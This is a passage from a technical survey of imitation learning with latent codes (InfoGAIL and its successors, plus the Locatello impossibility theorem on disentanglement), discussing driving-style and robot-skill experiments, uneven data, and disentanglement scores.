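These are good results on an easy version of the problem. There were two manoeuvres and two code values, and the experimenter knew that the numbers matched. Two conference reviewers of the paper by Li and colleagues asked what would happen if the numbers differed. One suggested running the three-circle task with 2, 4, 5 or 10 code values, but the published experiments do not include this test. Another reviewer objected to calling the two ways of turning or passing different driving styles. The objection seems fair, because overtaking on the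 left once is a single choice rather than a lasting tendency.

The paper's best-known comparison provides no evidence about latent factors, because Li and colleagues used no latent code in these runs. InfoGAIL drove an average of 1,226.68 units of distance before its runs ended, against 1,203.51 for the human, 914.45 for GAIL and 701.83 for behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues trained on 20 different recordings of 500 frames each and added a reward for driving faster. Without that reward, InfoGAIL's average distance fell to 1,123.89, below the human's. The comparison measures how much the added reward, the Wasserstein critic and a store of past rollouts help a policy to drive.

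### The same objective for robot skills

At about the same time, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, arrived at nearly the same objective for simulated robots. They call the code an intention, i. They wanted a policy whose actions vary widely when the intention is unknown and narrow to one skill when it is known, so they added the difference

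H(π(a|s)) − H(π(a|s, i))

to the quantity that the policy maximises. Bayes' rule turns this into a reward for log p(i|s, a), and a network estimates p(i|s, a) just as Q does in InfoGAIL. Hausman and colleagues also show that the same objective follows from InfoGAN's bound. They trained on shuffled state–action pairs, with no record of their order.

The table gives their results for a code with as many values as there were behaviours in the data.

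| Robot | Behaviours in the data | With the information term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | reaching two targets | both | one |
| Two-joint arm | reaching four targets | all four | two |
| Two-legged walker | running forwards, running backwards, jumping | all three, about as well as the experts | jumping |
| Humanoid | running forwards, running backwards, balancing | all three, but running backwards less well | balancing |

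These experiments support the information term more broadly than the driving tests do, because they cover several bodies and up to four behaviours. But the behaviours are easier to tell apart. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted both papers, noted that running forwards and running backwards are already well separated, and would have been more impressed by different styles of walking forwards.

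The same reviewer questioned the claim that the method segments demonstrations into skills. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still describes it that way. In the most relevant test, a robot arm had to grasp a block and then push it to a goal. As the reviewer understood it, the algorithm received grasping and pushing as separate demonstrations, so it did not have to find where one ended and the other began. After training, Hausman and colleagues changed the latent code by hand once the arm had grasped the block.

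Hausman and colleagues tried to avoid fixing the number of skills in advance by using a continuous code between −1 and 1. For the arm with two targets, different parts of this range came to correspond to different targets. With four targets, the policy reached only two of them. The researchers left discovering the number of skills to future work.

Another of their experiments shows what can happen when the code has too many values. They gave the arm a single target and demonstrations that all reached it in one consistent way, but used a code with two values. They also thinned out the expert's state–action pairs to make the two intentions easier to learn. The arm reached the target by a different route under each value. Hausman and colleagues present this as the discovery of different ways to accomplish a task, but it also means that the information term can create a difference the expert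 never showed. Someone who saw only the two routes might conclude that the demonstrations contained two strategies. Researchers therefore need to check a traversal of a policy's code against the recordings before treating it as a finding about the demonstrator.

### When one manoeuvre is much more common

Like InfoGAN's, InfoGAIL's uniform prior makes every code value equally common, and real recordings are rarely so even.

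Suppose that 90% of the recorded passes are on the right and that the two code values are equally likely. A policy that reproduces the data must also pass on the right 90% of the time. The code that follows the side as closely as possible then produces only right-hand passes under its first value. Under its second, it produces 80% right-hand and 20% left-hand passes. Before anyone knows the code, the uncertainty about the side is 0.325 nats. Once the code is known, it is zero for the first value and 0.500 for the second, or 0.250 on average. The code and the side therefore share only

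0.325 − 0.250 = 0.075 nats.

Now suppose that the driver sometimes pulls out early and sometimes late, and that the timing is as visible as the side. Out of 100 passes, 50 are early and on the right, 40 are late and on the right, and 10 are on the left. One code value can produce the 50 early right-hand passes and the other can produce the rest. An observer can now always tell which value the policy received, so the code carries the full 0.693 nats. This code and the previous one both reproduce the recordings exactly, so the discriminator scores them equally, but the information term is more than nine times as large for this one. Perfect training would therefore split the right-hand passes by timing and group the left-hand passes with the late ones.

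The policy could also pass on the right under one value and on the left under the other. This code would carry 0.693 nats as well, but half of all passes would be on the left, and the discriminator could detect the excess. If λ₁ were large, training might still settle on this solution, which would make the code easy to name but leave a policy that passes on the left more often than the demonstrators do.

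Giving the code the correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, does not ensure that it will represent the passing side. A code for side could then carry its maximum of 0.325 nats and reproduce the data, but so could a code for any other visible detail that divides the passes nine to one. Letting the algorithm learn the probabilities does not ensure it either, because in the formula as written, an even split by timing still gives 0.693 nats, more than twice the maximum for side.

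Experiments with images are consistent with this. Ojha and colleagues, whose Elastic-InfoGAN learns the probabilities, used normalised mutual information (NMI) to measure how well the code matched the true classes, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. On unevenly sampled digits, InfoGAN scored 0.777 with equal probabilities and 0.783 with the true ones. Learning the probabilities raised the score to 0.836, and adding the loss that makes Q treat an image and its altered copy alike raised it to 0.889.

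The difference was much larger for rendered cars. The score was 0.499 with equal probabilities, 0.451 with the true ones and 0.400 with learned ones, but it reached 0.850 with the extra loss. Correct frequencies did not help when the code could instead capture another visible difference, such as the direction a car faced.

### Methods for uneven demonstrations

Most imitation methods that learn several modes need roughly equal amounts of data for each, according to the abstract of *BAGAIL* (2024), which gives the example of driving on the left, keeping the lane and driving on the right. Behaviour cloning has a related weakness even without a latent code. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh et al., 2025) proves that a policy trained with equal weight on every state–action pair will copy the most common behaviours. A rare manoeuvre may then be missing from the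 policy altogether, and no code can produce it.

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem in *Ess-InfoGAIL* with a semi-supervised method. It uses one code for the type of behaviour and a continuous code for variation within each type. They train Q with labels on 0.5% to 2% of the data to match values of the first code to behaviours. As in Elastic-InfoGAN, the algorithm learns how common each value is. On the unlabelled recordings, a further term rewards Q for classifying each pair confidently, as long as its classifications overall match the learned frequencies.

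They compared this method with InfoGAIL on uneven demonstrations of five tasks. They also tested Elastic-InfoGAIL, their adaptation of the method for images, and ACGAIL, which uses labels for all the data. The scores are NMI between the code and the true behaviour:

| Method | Labels | Four circles | Arm reaching six targets | Arm pushing to six goals | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
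| InfoGAIL | none | 0.742 | 0.301 | 0.604 | 0.657 | 0.550 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | none | 0.773 | 0.311 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| ACGAIL | all | 0.783 | 0.537 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | 0.910 | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.696 |

Elastic-InfoGAIL and InfoGAIL both scored an average of 0.57 over the five tasks. The changes that worked so well for cars did not help with movement. Flipping a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but there is no equally obvious way to alter a robot's joint angles without changing what the robot is doing. Fu and colleagues used random noise and concluded that the approach has limited value without images.

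The labels seem to account for most of the improvement in Ess-InfoGAIL. Its average score of 0.79 fell by only 0.04 without the learned frequencies and by 0.05 without the term for unlabelled recordings. ACGAIL had far more labels but scored lower, perhaps because its labelled data were as uneven as the rest, whereas Fu and colleagues had labelled equal amounts of each behaviour for Ess-InfoGAIL. For the reaching arm, labels on 0.5% of the data were enough for Q to classify nearly 92% of the examples correctly.

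They also varied how uneven the data was for the reaching arm. When the most common target had up to 20 times as much data as the rarest, InfoGAIL scored 0.328 and Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.704. At a ratio of 200, their scores fell to 0.291 and 0.625. The comparison doesn't include an even data set, so it is unclear how much of InfoGAIL's low score comes from unevenness and how much from the difficulty of the task. With only two targets and a ratio of 100, a setting that resembles the overtaking example, InfoGAIL still scored only 0.329.

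A study of robot dogs found a split similar to the one between early and late passes. In *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot on motion recordings of real dogs, which contained very different amounts of walking, pacing, trotting, cantering and jumping. InfoGAIL tended to learn categories that the researchers did not want. For example, it separated fast trots from slow ones, which is a real difference but not the one they needed.

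They labelled less than 5% of the data, duplicated labelled examples of the rarer gaits, and trained a version of Ess-InfoGAIL. One code then selected among the five gaits, and the robot could switch between them well enough to complete an obstacle course at an average of 1.1 metres per second. Using labels this way requires someone to choose the number of behaviours and find examples of each before training. Only the continuous code was learned without labels. Changing it altered the angles of the robot's calf joints and, together with the speed command, let the robot adjust its stride before and after a jump.

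## Lasting driving styles and changing sub-tasks (2017–2020)

Each value of InfoGAIL's code selected a manoeuvre that took 100 frames. A driving style lasts much longer and belongs to a particular driver. This matters in simulators that test self-driving software, which often replay a few seconds of recorded traffic and then let a learned policy take over one of the cars. If the policy's code is drawn at random, as in InfoGAIL, a car that has been keeping 40 metres behind the next one may suddenly close the gap to 6 metres. With four equally common styles and a code that matched them perfectly, a random draw would give the car the wrong style three times out of four. The obvious remedy is to infer the code from the driver's recorded behaviour.

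### Inferring a style from five seconds of driving

Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, did this with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. It takes five seconds of states and actions, or 50 steps, and outputs a normal distribution over two numbers, z, that represent the driver's style. The decoder is a policy π(a|s, z) that receives the same z at every step and chooses the acceleration and turn rate. Training raises

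E_{z∼q}[(1/T) Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t, z)] − λ KL(q(z|s, a) ‖ p(z)),

where s and a without subscripts are the whole sequences and T is their length.

The code becomes informative because it helps the policy predict actions, although the objective does not reward mutual information directly. On an empty road at 20 metres per second, one driver speeds up and another slows down, so the state alone does not determine the action. The second term pulls the codes of all recordings towards the same distribution, which would erase the differences between drivers if its weight λ were too large. Morton and Kochenderfer raised λ gradually and stopped at 0.05. Because z is continuous, they did not have to choose a number of styles.

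They needed drivers whose true styles they knew, so they generated recordings with rule-based drivers on an oval track. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead, and a second model, MOBIL, decides when to change lanes. Morton and Kochenderfer wrote four sets of IDM parameters by hand:

| Style | Desired speed | Minimum gap | Time gap | Maximum acceleration |
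|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 1 m/s² |
| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 1 m/s² |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 5 m/s² |

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives the IDM formula in full. Under this formula, a driver who matches the speed of the car ahead wants a gap equal to the minimum gap plus the distance covered in the time gap. At 20 metres per second, a speeder wants a gap of 40 metres and an aggressive driver wants 6 metres. Each car also had a slightly different desired speed, so two drivers of the same style did not behave identically.

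After training, the codes for the four styles occupied largely separate regions. The two fast styles were most clearly separated from the two slow ones, and within each pair the codes also separated by following distance. Morton and Kochenderfer then set the code by hand to each style in turn. Cars that started at about 20 metres per second were travelling at about 10, 15, 30 and 30 metres per second five seconds later, close to the desired speeds of the four styles. When following another car, the policy left a much shorter gap with the aggressive code than with the speeder code. It also predicted speed better than two policies without an explicit style code, especially over longer periods.

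However, the plot of the codes came from traffic in which every car had the same style. In mixed traffic, an aggressive driver stuck behind a passive one has to drive slowly, and five seconds of driving may reveal less about either driver. The policy also learned by behaviour cloning, so its errors could compound. Morton and Kochenderfer tested it only on the straight parts of the track, with the turn rate fixed at zero, and considered it unsuitable for simulating real traffic.

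### Burn-InfoGAIL

*Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* combines an inferred code with GAIL's practice in a simulator. Kuefler and Kochenderfer call the opening stretch of recorded driving a burn-in demonstration. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a burn-in demonstration by one of the expert drivers.
2. Let the inference network Q assign one of four codes to each state–action pair in it, and choose the most frequent.
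3. Let the policy take over where the expert stopped, with that code held fixed.
4. Update the discriminator, Q and the policy as in the Wasserstein version of InfoGAIL, with the chosen code as Q's target.

The part of the objective that concerns the code is

I = H(z′) − C.

z′ is the code chosen in the second step, and C is the average of −log Q(z′|s, a), which is small when Q predicts that code well. H(z′) is the entropy of the codes over all burn-in demonstrations. This entropy is constant in InfoGAN and InfoGAIL, where the experimenter fixes the distribution of the codes, but in Burn-InfoGAIL the codes come from Q, so it can fall during training.

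Kuefler and Kochenderfer therefore gave the entropy its own weight, λ. With four codes, the entropy is highest, at ln 4 or 1.39 nats, when all four are equally common. Maximising it makes sense only if the driving styles are equally common too, which was their working assumption. They left data with uneven styles to future work.

### Adjusted mutual information

Fu and colleagues used NMI to compare codes with true behaviours, but even random groupings get an NMI above zero on average. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed that the average score of random groupings rises with the number of groups, most noticeably when each group contains few examples. A random division into seven groups is thus more likely to score well than a random division into three. Their adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the part due to chance:

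AMI(U, V) = (I(U; V) − E[I]) / (√(H(U)H(V)) − E[I]).

U is the true grouping, V is the grouping being tested, and E[I] is the average mutual information between random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

If a program randomly divides four recordings, two of passive drivers and two of aggressive ones, into two pairs, there are three possible divisions, and only one is correct. NMI is 1 for the correct division and 0 for the other two, so random division scores 0.33 on average. The expected mutual information is a third of 0.69 nats, or 0.23. AMI is therefore 1 for the correct division and −0.5 for each of the others, so its average is zero.

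### A perfect score with a single code

Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested the entropy term by training ten models with λ = 0 and ten with λ = 500. Without the term, Q learned to predict its own codes with perfect accuracy, but the AMI between those codes and the true styles was zero because Q had assigned every driver the same code. It could then predict that code for every rollout without using information about how the car drove.

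With λ = 0, nothing in the objective discourages assigning one code to everyone, which is the easiest way to make Q always predict correctly and so reduce C to zero. Computing the full formula, H(z′) − C, would have revealed the problem, because with a single code both terms are zero and so is the information. With λ = 500, training used all four codes about equally often, and Q's accuracy and the AMI rose together.

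Q's accuracy alone gave no reason to reject the collapsed model, because it measured how well Q matched labels that Q itself had produced. High accuracy means more in InfoGAN, where the program draws the code independently of Q and makes every value equally likely, so Q can succeed only if the image reveals the code. When a model produces its own targets, its accuracy means little unless the researchers also report how varied those targets were.

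Varied targets would still not show that the codes represent styles. If Q assigned codes by each car's lane, and the policy kept to its lane, all the codes could be in regular use and Q could predict them perfectly, but their AMI with driving style could still be close to zero. The entropy term rules out giving every driver the same code, but it does not favour style over lane. Detecting the difference requires information from outside the model, in this case the styles that the researchers had programmed into the drivers.

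### How well Burn-InfoGAIL recovered the four styles

Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained on 960 five-second recordings and tested on another 480. For the final test, they chose the model with the highest AMI, so they used the true styles to select a model but not to train it.

| Method | Style labels in training | AMI on new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | none | 0.0 |
| InfoGAIL | none | 0.16 |
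| VAE + SVM | yes | 0.22 |
| VAE + k-means | none | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | none | 0.38 |
| SVM | yes | 0.95 |

The VAE here is Morton and Kochenderfer's model. Burn-InfoGAIL did best among the methods without labels, but its score of 0.38 is modest. It recovered less information about the true styles than aperfect split between fast and slow styles would provide. A code that made this split, used its four values equally often and revealed nothing about following distance would share 0.69 of 1.39 nats with the true styles and score about 0.5.

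The SVM trained with labels reached 0.95 on the raw features, so the recordings contained enough information to do much better. K-means scored zero on the same data, so style was not the main difference between the examples. Style was also hard to recover from the VAE's codes, even for an SVM trained with labels, which is surprising after the clear separation in Morton and Kochenderfer's plot. Mixed traffic may be part of the reason, though the SVM could still find the styles in the raw features.

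Varying Burn-InfoGAIL's code gives similar results. Kuefler and Kochenderfer started the policy ten times from the same scene with each code. They called one code aggressive because its cars drove farther and changed lanes more often, and another passive because its cars did less of both. The other two codes fell in between, where one would expect speeders and tailgaters, but the paths alone do not show which code was which.

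In the driving test, each policy controlled a simulated car for 30 seconds in 1,000 scenes. Performance was measured as the share of time steps with a serious error. The simulator kept running after one occurred.

| Method | Off the road | In collision | Driving backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| VAE | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

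The VAE's car was off the road three quarters of the time, so its low collision rate is not evidence of good driving. Burn-InfoGAIL offered the best balance and stayed closest to the expert's speed and position over the 30 seconds. GAIL, which had no code, preserved differences between drivers for about ten seconds, probably because each car started at its driver's speed and had little need to change it. It then drifted towards an average way of driving. None of the learned policies drove safely, and the conference version of the paper adds that the rule-based experts almost never made any of these errors.

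All of these style results come from artificial drivers with four distinct sets of parameters. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reviewed this line of work in 2020 and reported other experiments on recordings from a real highway in Los Angeles, but the results for separating styles still came from the oval track. Human drivers may vary continuously, and nobody has the true style labels needed to calculate an AMI for them.

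### Codes that change during a recording

A single code per recording cannot represent the changing stages of a task, such as driving along a lane, changing lanes and then braking. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a sequence of codes c₁, c₂, …, one for each time step. Each code represents the current sub-task. The model has to learn what each sub-task involves and when to switch.

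Mutual information causes a problem here. For a whole trajectory τ, it is

I(τ; c) = H(c) − Σ_t H(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ).

An inference network trained to raise this quantity estimates each code from the entire trajectory, including everything that happens after time t. Sharma and colleagues wanted to use the same network to choose the next sub-task while the agent is acting, when the rest of the trajectory does not exist yet. They replaced mutual information with directed information:

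I(τ → c) = H(c) − Σ_t H(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ_{1:t}).

The only change is that τ_{1:t} stops at the current state. The lower bound has the same form as InfoGAN's, with log q(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ_{1:t}) in place of log Q(c|x).

Suppose a car reaches a fork and a coin toss sets the code to "left" or "right". The complete recording shows which way the car went, so the code and the trajectory share 0.69 nats of mutual information. The toss can't be predicted from anything before the fork, so the directed information is zero. Directed information favours sub-tasks whose start can be predicted from earlier events, such as braking when a red light comes into view.

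Sharma and colleagues first train a VAE on the demonstrations. Its encoder takes the current state and the previous code and outputs the next code, and its decoder predicts the expert's action from the state and the code. They then run the encoder over the demonstrations to obtain sequences of codes, and train a policy with GAIL to act under those codes. In practice they keep the encoder fixed during this second stage and leave out H(c). The second stage therefore improves the policy's performance on sub-tasks that the first stage has already discovered. The fixed encoder also prevents the codes from collapsing to a single value, as they did in Burn-InfoGAIL without its entropy term.

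In one experiment, an agent had to take the shortest path to an apple in a grid with four rooms. One code moved the agent from the first room towards the third and from the second towards the fourth, and another moved it in the opposite direction. The policy switched between codes to reach apples in different rooms.

In another experiment, the expert demonstrations showed a point tracing a circle clockwise and then anticlockwise. The point passed through every position in both directions, so the policy could determine which way to go only from the code. The model learned one code for each direction. By reversing the order of the codes, Sharma and colleagues could make it trace the circle anticlockwise first, which no demonstration had shown.

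They obtained this division only after adding a penalty for switching codes. Without it, the encoder divided the circles into semicircles. In an appendix, they call this "a valid solution" that does not match the intuitive one. For example, one code might cover all movement to the right and the other all movement to the left, and the position and code would still determine the direction at every moment. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either division, so the preference for few switches came from the researchers.

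The harder tests used two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The codes changed roughly in time with the movement and corresponded to phases such as jumping, being in mid-air and landing. The model found similar phases for the hopper when Sharma and colleagues allowed eight codes instead of four. These results also come from looking at plots, and the paper gives no score for how well the phases match an independent description of the gait.

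It does report the total reward that each policy earned:

| Task | GAIL | VAE stage only | Directed-Info GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 219 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 3,623 | 499 | 3,662 |
| Walker | 4,858 | 1,550 | 5,084 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | −13.3 | −14.1 | −11.7 |

The second stage performed much better than the VAE, whose errors compounded. But plain GAIL, which has no sub-tasks, got about as much reward on the first three tasks, so a high reward is not evidence that a model has found the right sub-tasks.

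On the last task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The model divided the 500 demonstrations correctly into picking and placing, whereas the earlier method by Hausman and colleagues needed a person to change the code once the arm had grasped a block. Neither GAIL nor Directed-Info GAIL could complete the task at first, because the arm reached the object but did not grasp it. Sharma and colleagues then added a term that trained the policy to copy the expert's actions directly. This raised the average reward for Directed-Info GAIL to −9.5, compared with −12.1 for GAIL with the same term. The spread between attempts was large, at about 5 points, but they also observed that Directed-Info GAIL succeeded much more often. The sub-task code may have helped because the scene looks almost the same just before and just after the grasp, while the correct action is different.

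### Choosing a manoeuvre with labelled data

Researchers who already know which manoeuvres matter can label them. In *Triple-GAIL*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that methods without labels tend to separate behaviours without regard to their meaning or the context of the task. They also object to drawing the latent code at random, since a real driver looks at the traffic to decide whether to change lanes.

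Their method adds a third network, the selector, to GAIL's policy and discriminator. The selector uses the current state and the previous action to choose a manoeuvre, and the policy carries it out. The discriminator evaluates the state, action and label together, so a lane change to the right counts as a mistake if its label is "left". Two further terms train the selector on the experts' labels and on the policy's own rollouts.

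Fei and colleagues tested this on 150 13-second recordings of human drivers on a Californian motorway. Simple rules labelled 50 as left lane changes, 50 as lane keeping and 50 as right lane changes. The selector chose the correct manoeuvre 90.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.3% without the term for the policy's rollouts, and to 69.6% without the term for the experts' labels. The 69.6% is still well above the 33% expected by chance, but it does not measure how well the method would work without any labels, because the discriminator still used them.

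The policy drove through the section of road without a collision in 80.9% of attempts, compared with 73.9% for GAIL and 6.8% for behaviour cloning. Fei and colleagues did not compare it with InfoGAIL, because that method needs someone to specify the code by hand. It is therefore unclear how well an unsupervised method would have done on these recordings.

They also trained the method to play a small strategy game against two built-in opponents that require different tactics. It won 73.9% of games against one opponent and 68.3% against the other. When they replaced the selector's choice with the correct label, it won 78.9% and 76.3%. The experts won more than 90% of games against each opponent, so choosing the wrong tactic accounted for only part of the gap.

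The labels make clear what the codes mean, but they limit the method to the three manoeuvres the researchers listed. It could not reveal, for example, that some drivers slow down before changing lanes while others speed up.

### Sub-tasks in mixed team demonstrations

A later method falls between these two approaches. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025), Seo and Unhelkar consider teams whose members divide the work differently from one demonstration to the next. In one task, two workers share jobs at several conveyor belts, and each sees only the area nearby. The recordings show what the workers did but not which job each had in mind.

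The DTIL algorithm learns two policies for each team member. One chooses the next sub-task from the current observation and the previous sub-task, and the other chooses an action from the observation and the current sub-task. Training alternates between two steps. The program first labels each recording with the most probable sequence of sub-tasks under the current policies. It then runs those policies in a simulator and updates them so that their observations, actions and sub-tasks occur with the same frequencies as in the labelled recordings. Researchers have to set the number of sub-tasks in advance.

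Like Burn-InfoGAIL, DTIL learns from labels it produces itself. It could therefore keep dividing the work into sub-tasks in a consistent but unexpected way, even after repeated training. Seo and Unhelkar acknowledge that several solutions can reproduce the same demonstrations. To choose between these solutions, they let the user supply the true sub-tasks for some of the recordings.

They tested this option with labels for 20% of the recordings, using artificial workers whose sub-tasks they knew. With these labels, DTIL identified the current sub-task correctly 57% to 78% of the time, depending on the task and the team member. Random guessing would be correct 25% to 50% of the time. In the two-worker version of the conveyor-belt task with the fewest jobs, the labels raised the average reward from 16.8 to 21.6, close to the experts' 24.1.

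In another task, Movers, DTIL earned −108 without labels and −99 with them, matching the experts. But a method with no sub-tasks earned −107, so reward is again weak evidence that a model has recovered the sub-tasks. An older method, BTIL, identified the sub-tasks with about 90% accuracy, compared with DTIL's 78%, but its policy earned −150, no better than behaviour cloning.

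## Why data alone cannot single out the right factors (2018–2021)

Several codes in the earlier experiments described the data correctly, but not in the way the researchers wanted. InfoGAIL separated fast trots from slow ones instead of separating gaits, and Directed-Info GAIL divided a circle into semicircles. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot remove this kind of ambiguity. Whatever factors generated a data set, infinitely many other sets of factors could have generated the same data. To find the factors a person has in mind, a method therefore needs something besides unlabelled data, such as a suitable network design, a few labels or an assumption about how the factors work.

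### Four driving styles and a code with two values

The four artificial styles from the oval track provide a small example. Suppose that drivers are either fast or slow and keep either a close or a long distance, and that all four combinations are equally common. If a code has two equally likely values and each style belongs to one of them, there are three ways to divide the styles:

| First code value | Second code value | What the code follows |
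|---|---|---|
| speeder, aggressive | passive, tailgater | speed |
| tailgater, aggressive | passive, speeder | distance |
| passive, aggressive | speeder, tailgater | whether speed and distance match in caution |

If an observer can always recognise the style, each of these codes carries the full 0.693 nats and reproduces the data exactly. The last code, which groups "fast and close" with "slow and distant", is the hardest to name, but InfoGAIL's objective does not penalise it.

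Adding a second two-valued code does not help. The two codes have four combinations of values, one for each style, and these can be paired with the styles in 24 ways. In eight of the pairings, one code follows speed and the other follows distance. In the other 16, one code follows the caution match. All 24 carry the maximum information of 1.386 nats.

Imperfect observation can partly break the tie. Suppose an observer misjudges speed one time in ten and, independently, distance one time in ten. A code for speed or for distance then carries 0.368 nats. To recover the caution match, the observer has to judge both and gets the answer wrong 18% of the time, so a code for the match carries only 0.222 nats. The information term is now higher for the simpler codes, though it is still the same for speed and distance. This kind of noise may be one reason why these methods often find factors that people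 recognise.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers continuous codes. It concerns a latent variable z with at least two independent dimensions, so that its density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Locatello and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, each mapping the possible values of z onto themselves, for which

∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u, and

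P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u.

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one dimension of z changes every dimension of f(z), so the two are completely entangled. The condition on the probabilities means that f(z) still has the same distribution as z.

Suppose a generator G turns z into data. A second generator could take f(z) as its input, undo f, and then run G. It would produce the same data with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the data cannot show which generator produced them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues explain in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that this is true even with infinite data.

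The proof constructs f explicitly. Take two independent codes, s for speed and d for distance, each uniform between 0 and 1:

1. Convert each code into a standard normal variable, a = Φ⁻¹(s) and b = Φ⁻¹(d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2.
3. Convert both results back to the range from 0 to 1 by applying Φ.

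The rotation leaves the distribution unchanged because the joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the uniform codes directly would change their distribution, because a square turned by 45 degrees has corners outside the original square. For codes with other distributions, an extra step at the start makes each one uniform, and a matching step at the end restores its original distribution. Almost any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many such functions.

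Three drivers show the effect:

| Driver | Speed | Distance | New code 1 | New code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Drivers A and B differ only in speed, but they differ in both new codes. Drivers A and C differ only in new code 1, but C is slower and keeps a longer distance. In a latent traversal, lowering new code 1 would make the car both slow down and drop back. A viewer might well call this factor "caution" and consider it a successful discovery.

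Because f is invertible, knowing the new codes is equivalent to knowing the old ones. Their mutual information with the output is therefore identical:

I(f(c); x) = I(c; x).

The GAN objective is identical too, because the outputs have the same distribution. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020) likewise point out in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that a fully entangled continuous code can have infinite mutual information with the image.

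The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible data set. As Locatello and colleagues note, a method may still work on the data sets people care about. To do so, it needs an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and the data must have a structure that matches that bias.

### Two disentanglement scores

Researchers who know the true factors can measure how much a model has mixed them. The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih introduced in 2018, tests whether holding one factor fixed also holds one code fixed. Researchers choose a factor and generate a batch of examples that share its value but vary in everything else. They encode the batch and find the code that varies least relative to its usual variation. A simple classifier then predicts the chosen factor from that code, and the score is its accuracy.

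If one code follows speed and the other follows distance, fixing the speed fixes the first code, and the score is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, fixing the speed reduces the variation of both codes equally, so the classifier does no better than chance and the score is 0.5.

The mutual information gap (MIG) tests whether a single code carries the information about each factor. For each factor z_k, it takes the mutual information with the most informative code, v₁, subtracts the mutual information with the next most informative, v₂, and divides by the factor's entropy:

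[I(v₁; z_k) − I(v₂; z_k)] / H(z_k).

The MIG is the average gap over all factors. Suppose that in the four-style example one code follows speed and the other follows the caution match. The gap for speed is 1. The gap for distance is 0, because neither code alone reveals the distance, although the two together determine it. The MIG is therefore 0.5.

The two scores can give very different results for the same model:

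| Codes | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speed and caution match | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Speed and distance, mixed by a 45-degree rotation | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Speed and distance, mixed by a 20-degree rotation | 1.00 | about 0.3 |

After a 20-degree rotation, one code still varies much less than the other when speed is fixed, so the classifier always identifies the fixed factor correctly. The MIG is much lower because each code now gives only an approximate value for its main factor and also contains a little information about the other. A model can therefore have a high FactorVAE score even when its codes mix the factors considerably. Both scores are computed without a person looking at the output.

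### What InfoGAN's inference network can contribute

The theorem applies to mutual information, whereas InfoGAN maximises a bound on it that depends on the inference network Q. For continuous codes, Chen and colleagues used a factored Q, which predicts a separate normal distribution for each code and cannot represent correlations between codes. This might seem to favour codes that follow separate factors.

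With the standard deviation fixed at one, as in the released program, the bound generally does not favour the original codes over the mixed ones, because it depends only on the sum of Q's squared errors. If the image reveals the codes exactly, this sum is zero for both. If some error remains and the codes are normally distributed, a rotation leaves the sum unchanged. For uniform codes, the conversions before and after the rotation can change the sum somewhat, but there is no general reason for the change to favour speed and distance.

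A factored Q that also learned the size of its errors could break the tie in some cases. If it estimates speed with a standard error of 0.1 and distance with a standard error of 0.4, and the errors are independent, then after a 45-degree rotation both errors have a standard deviation of about 0.29 and are correlated. A factored Q cannot represent that correlation, so the bound is 0.75 nats lower for the mixed codes. If the two original standard errors were equal, the rotated errors would also be independent and the tie would remain.

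For discrete codes, factoring Q makes no difference when the style is fully visible. In all 24 assignments of styles to two codes, Q can recover each code separately with certainty.

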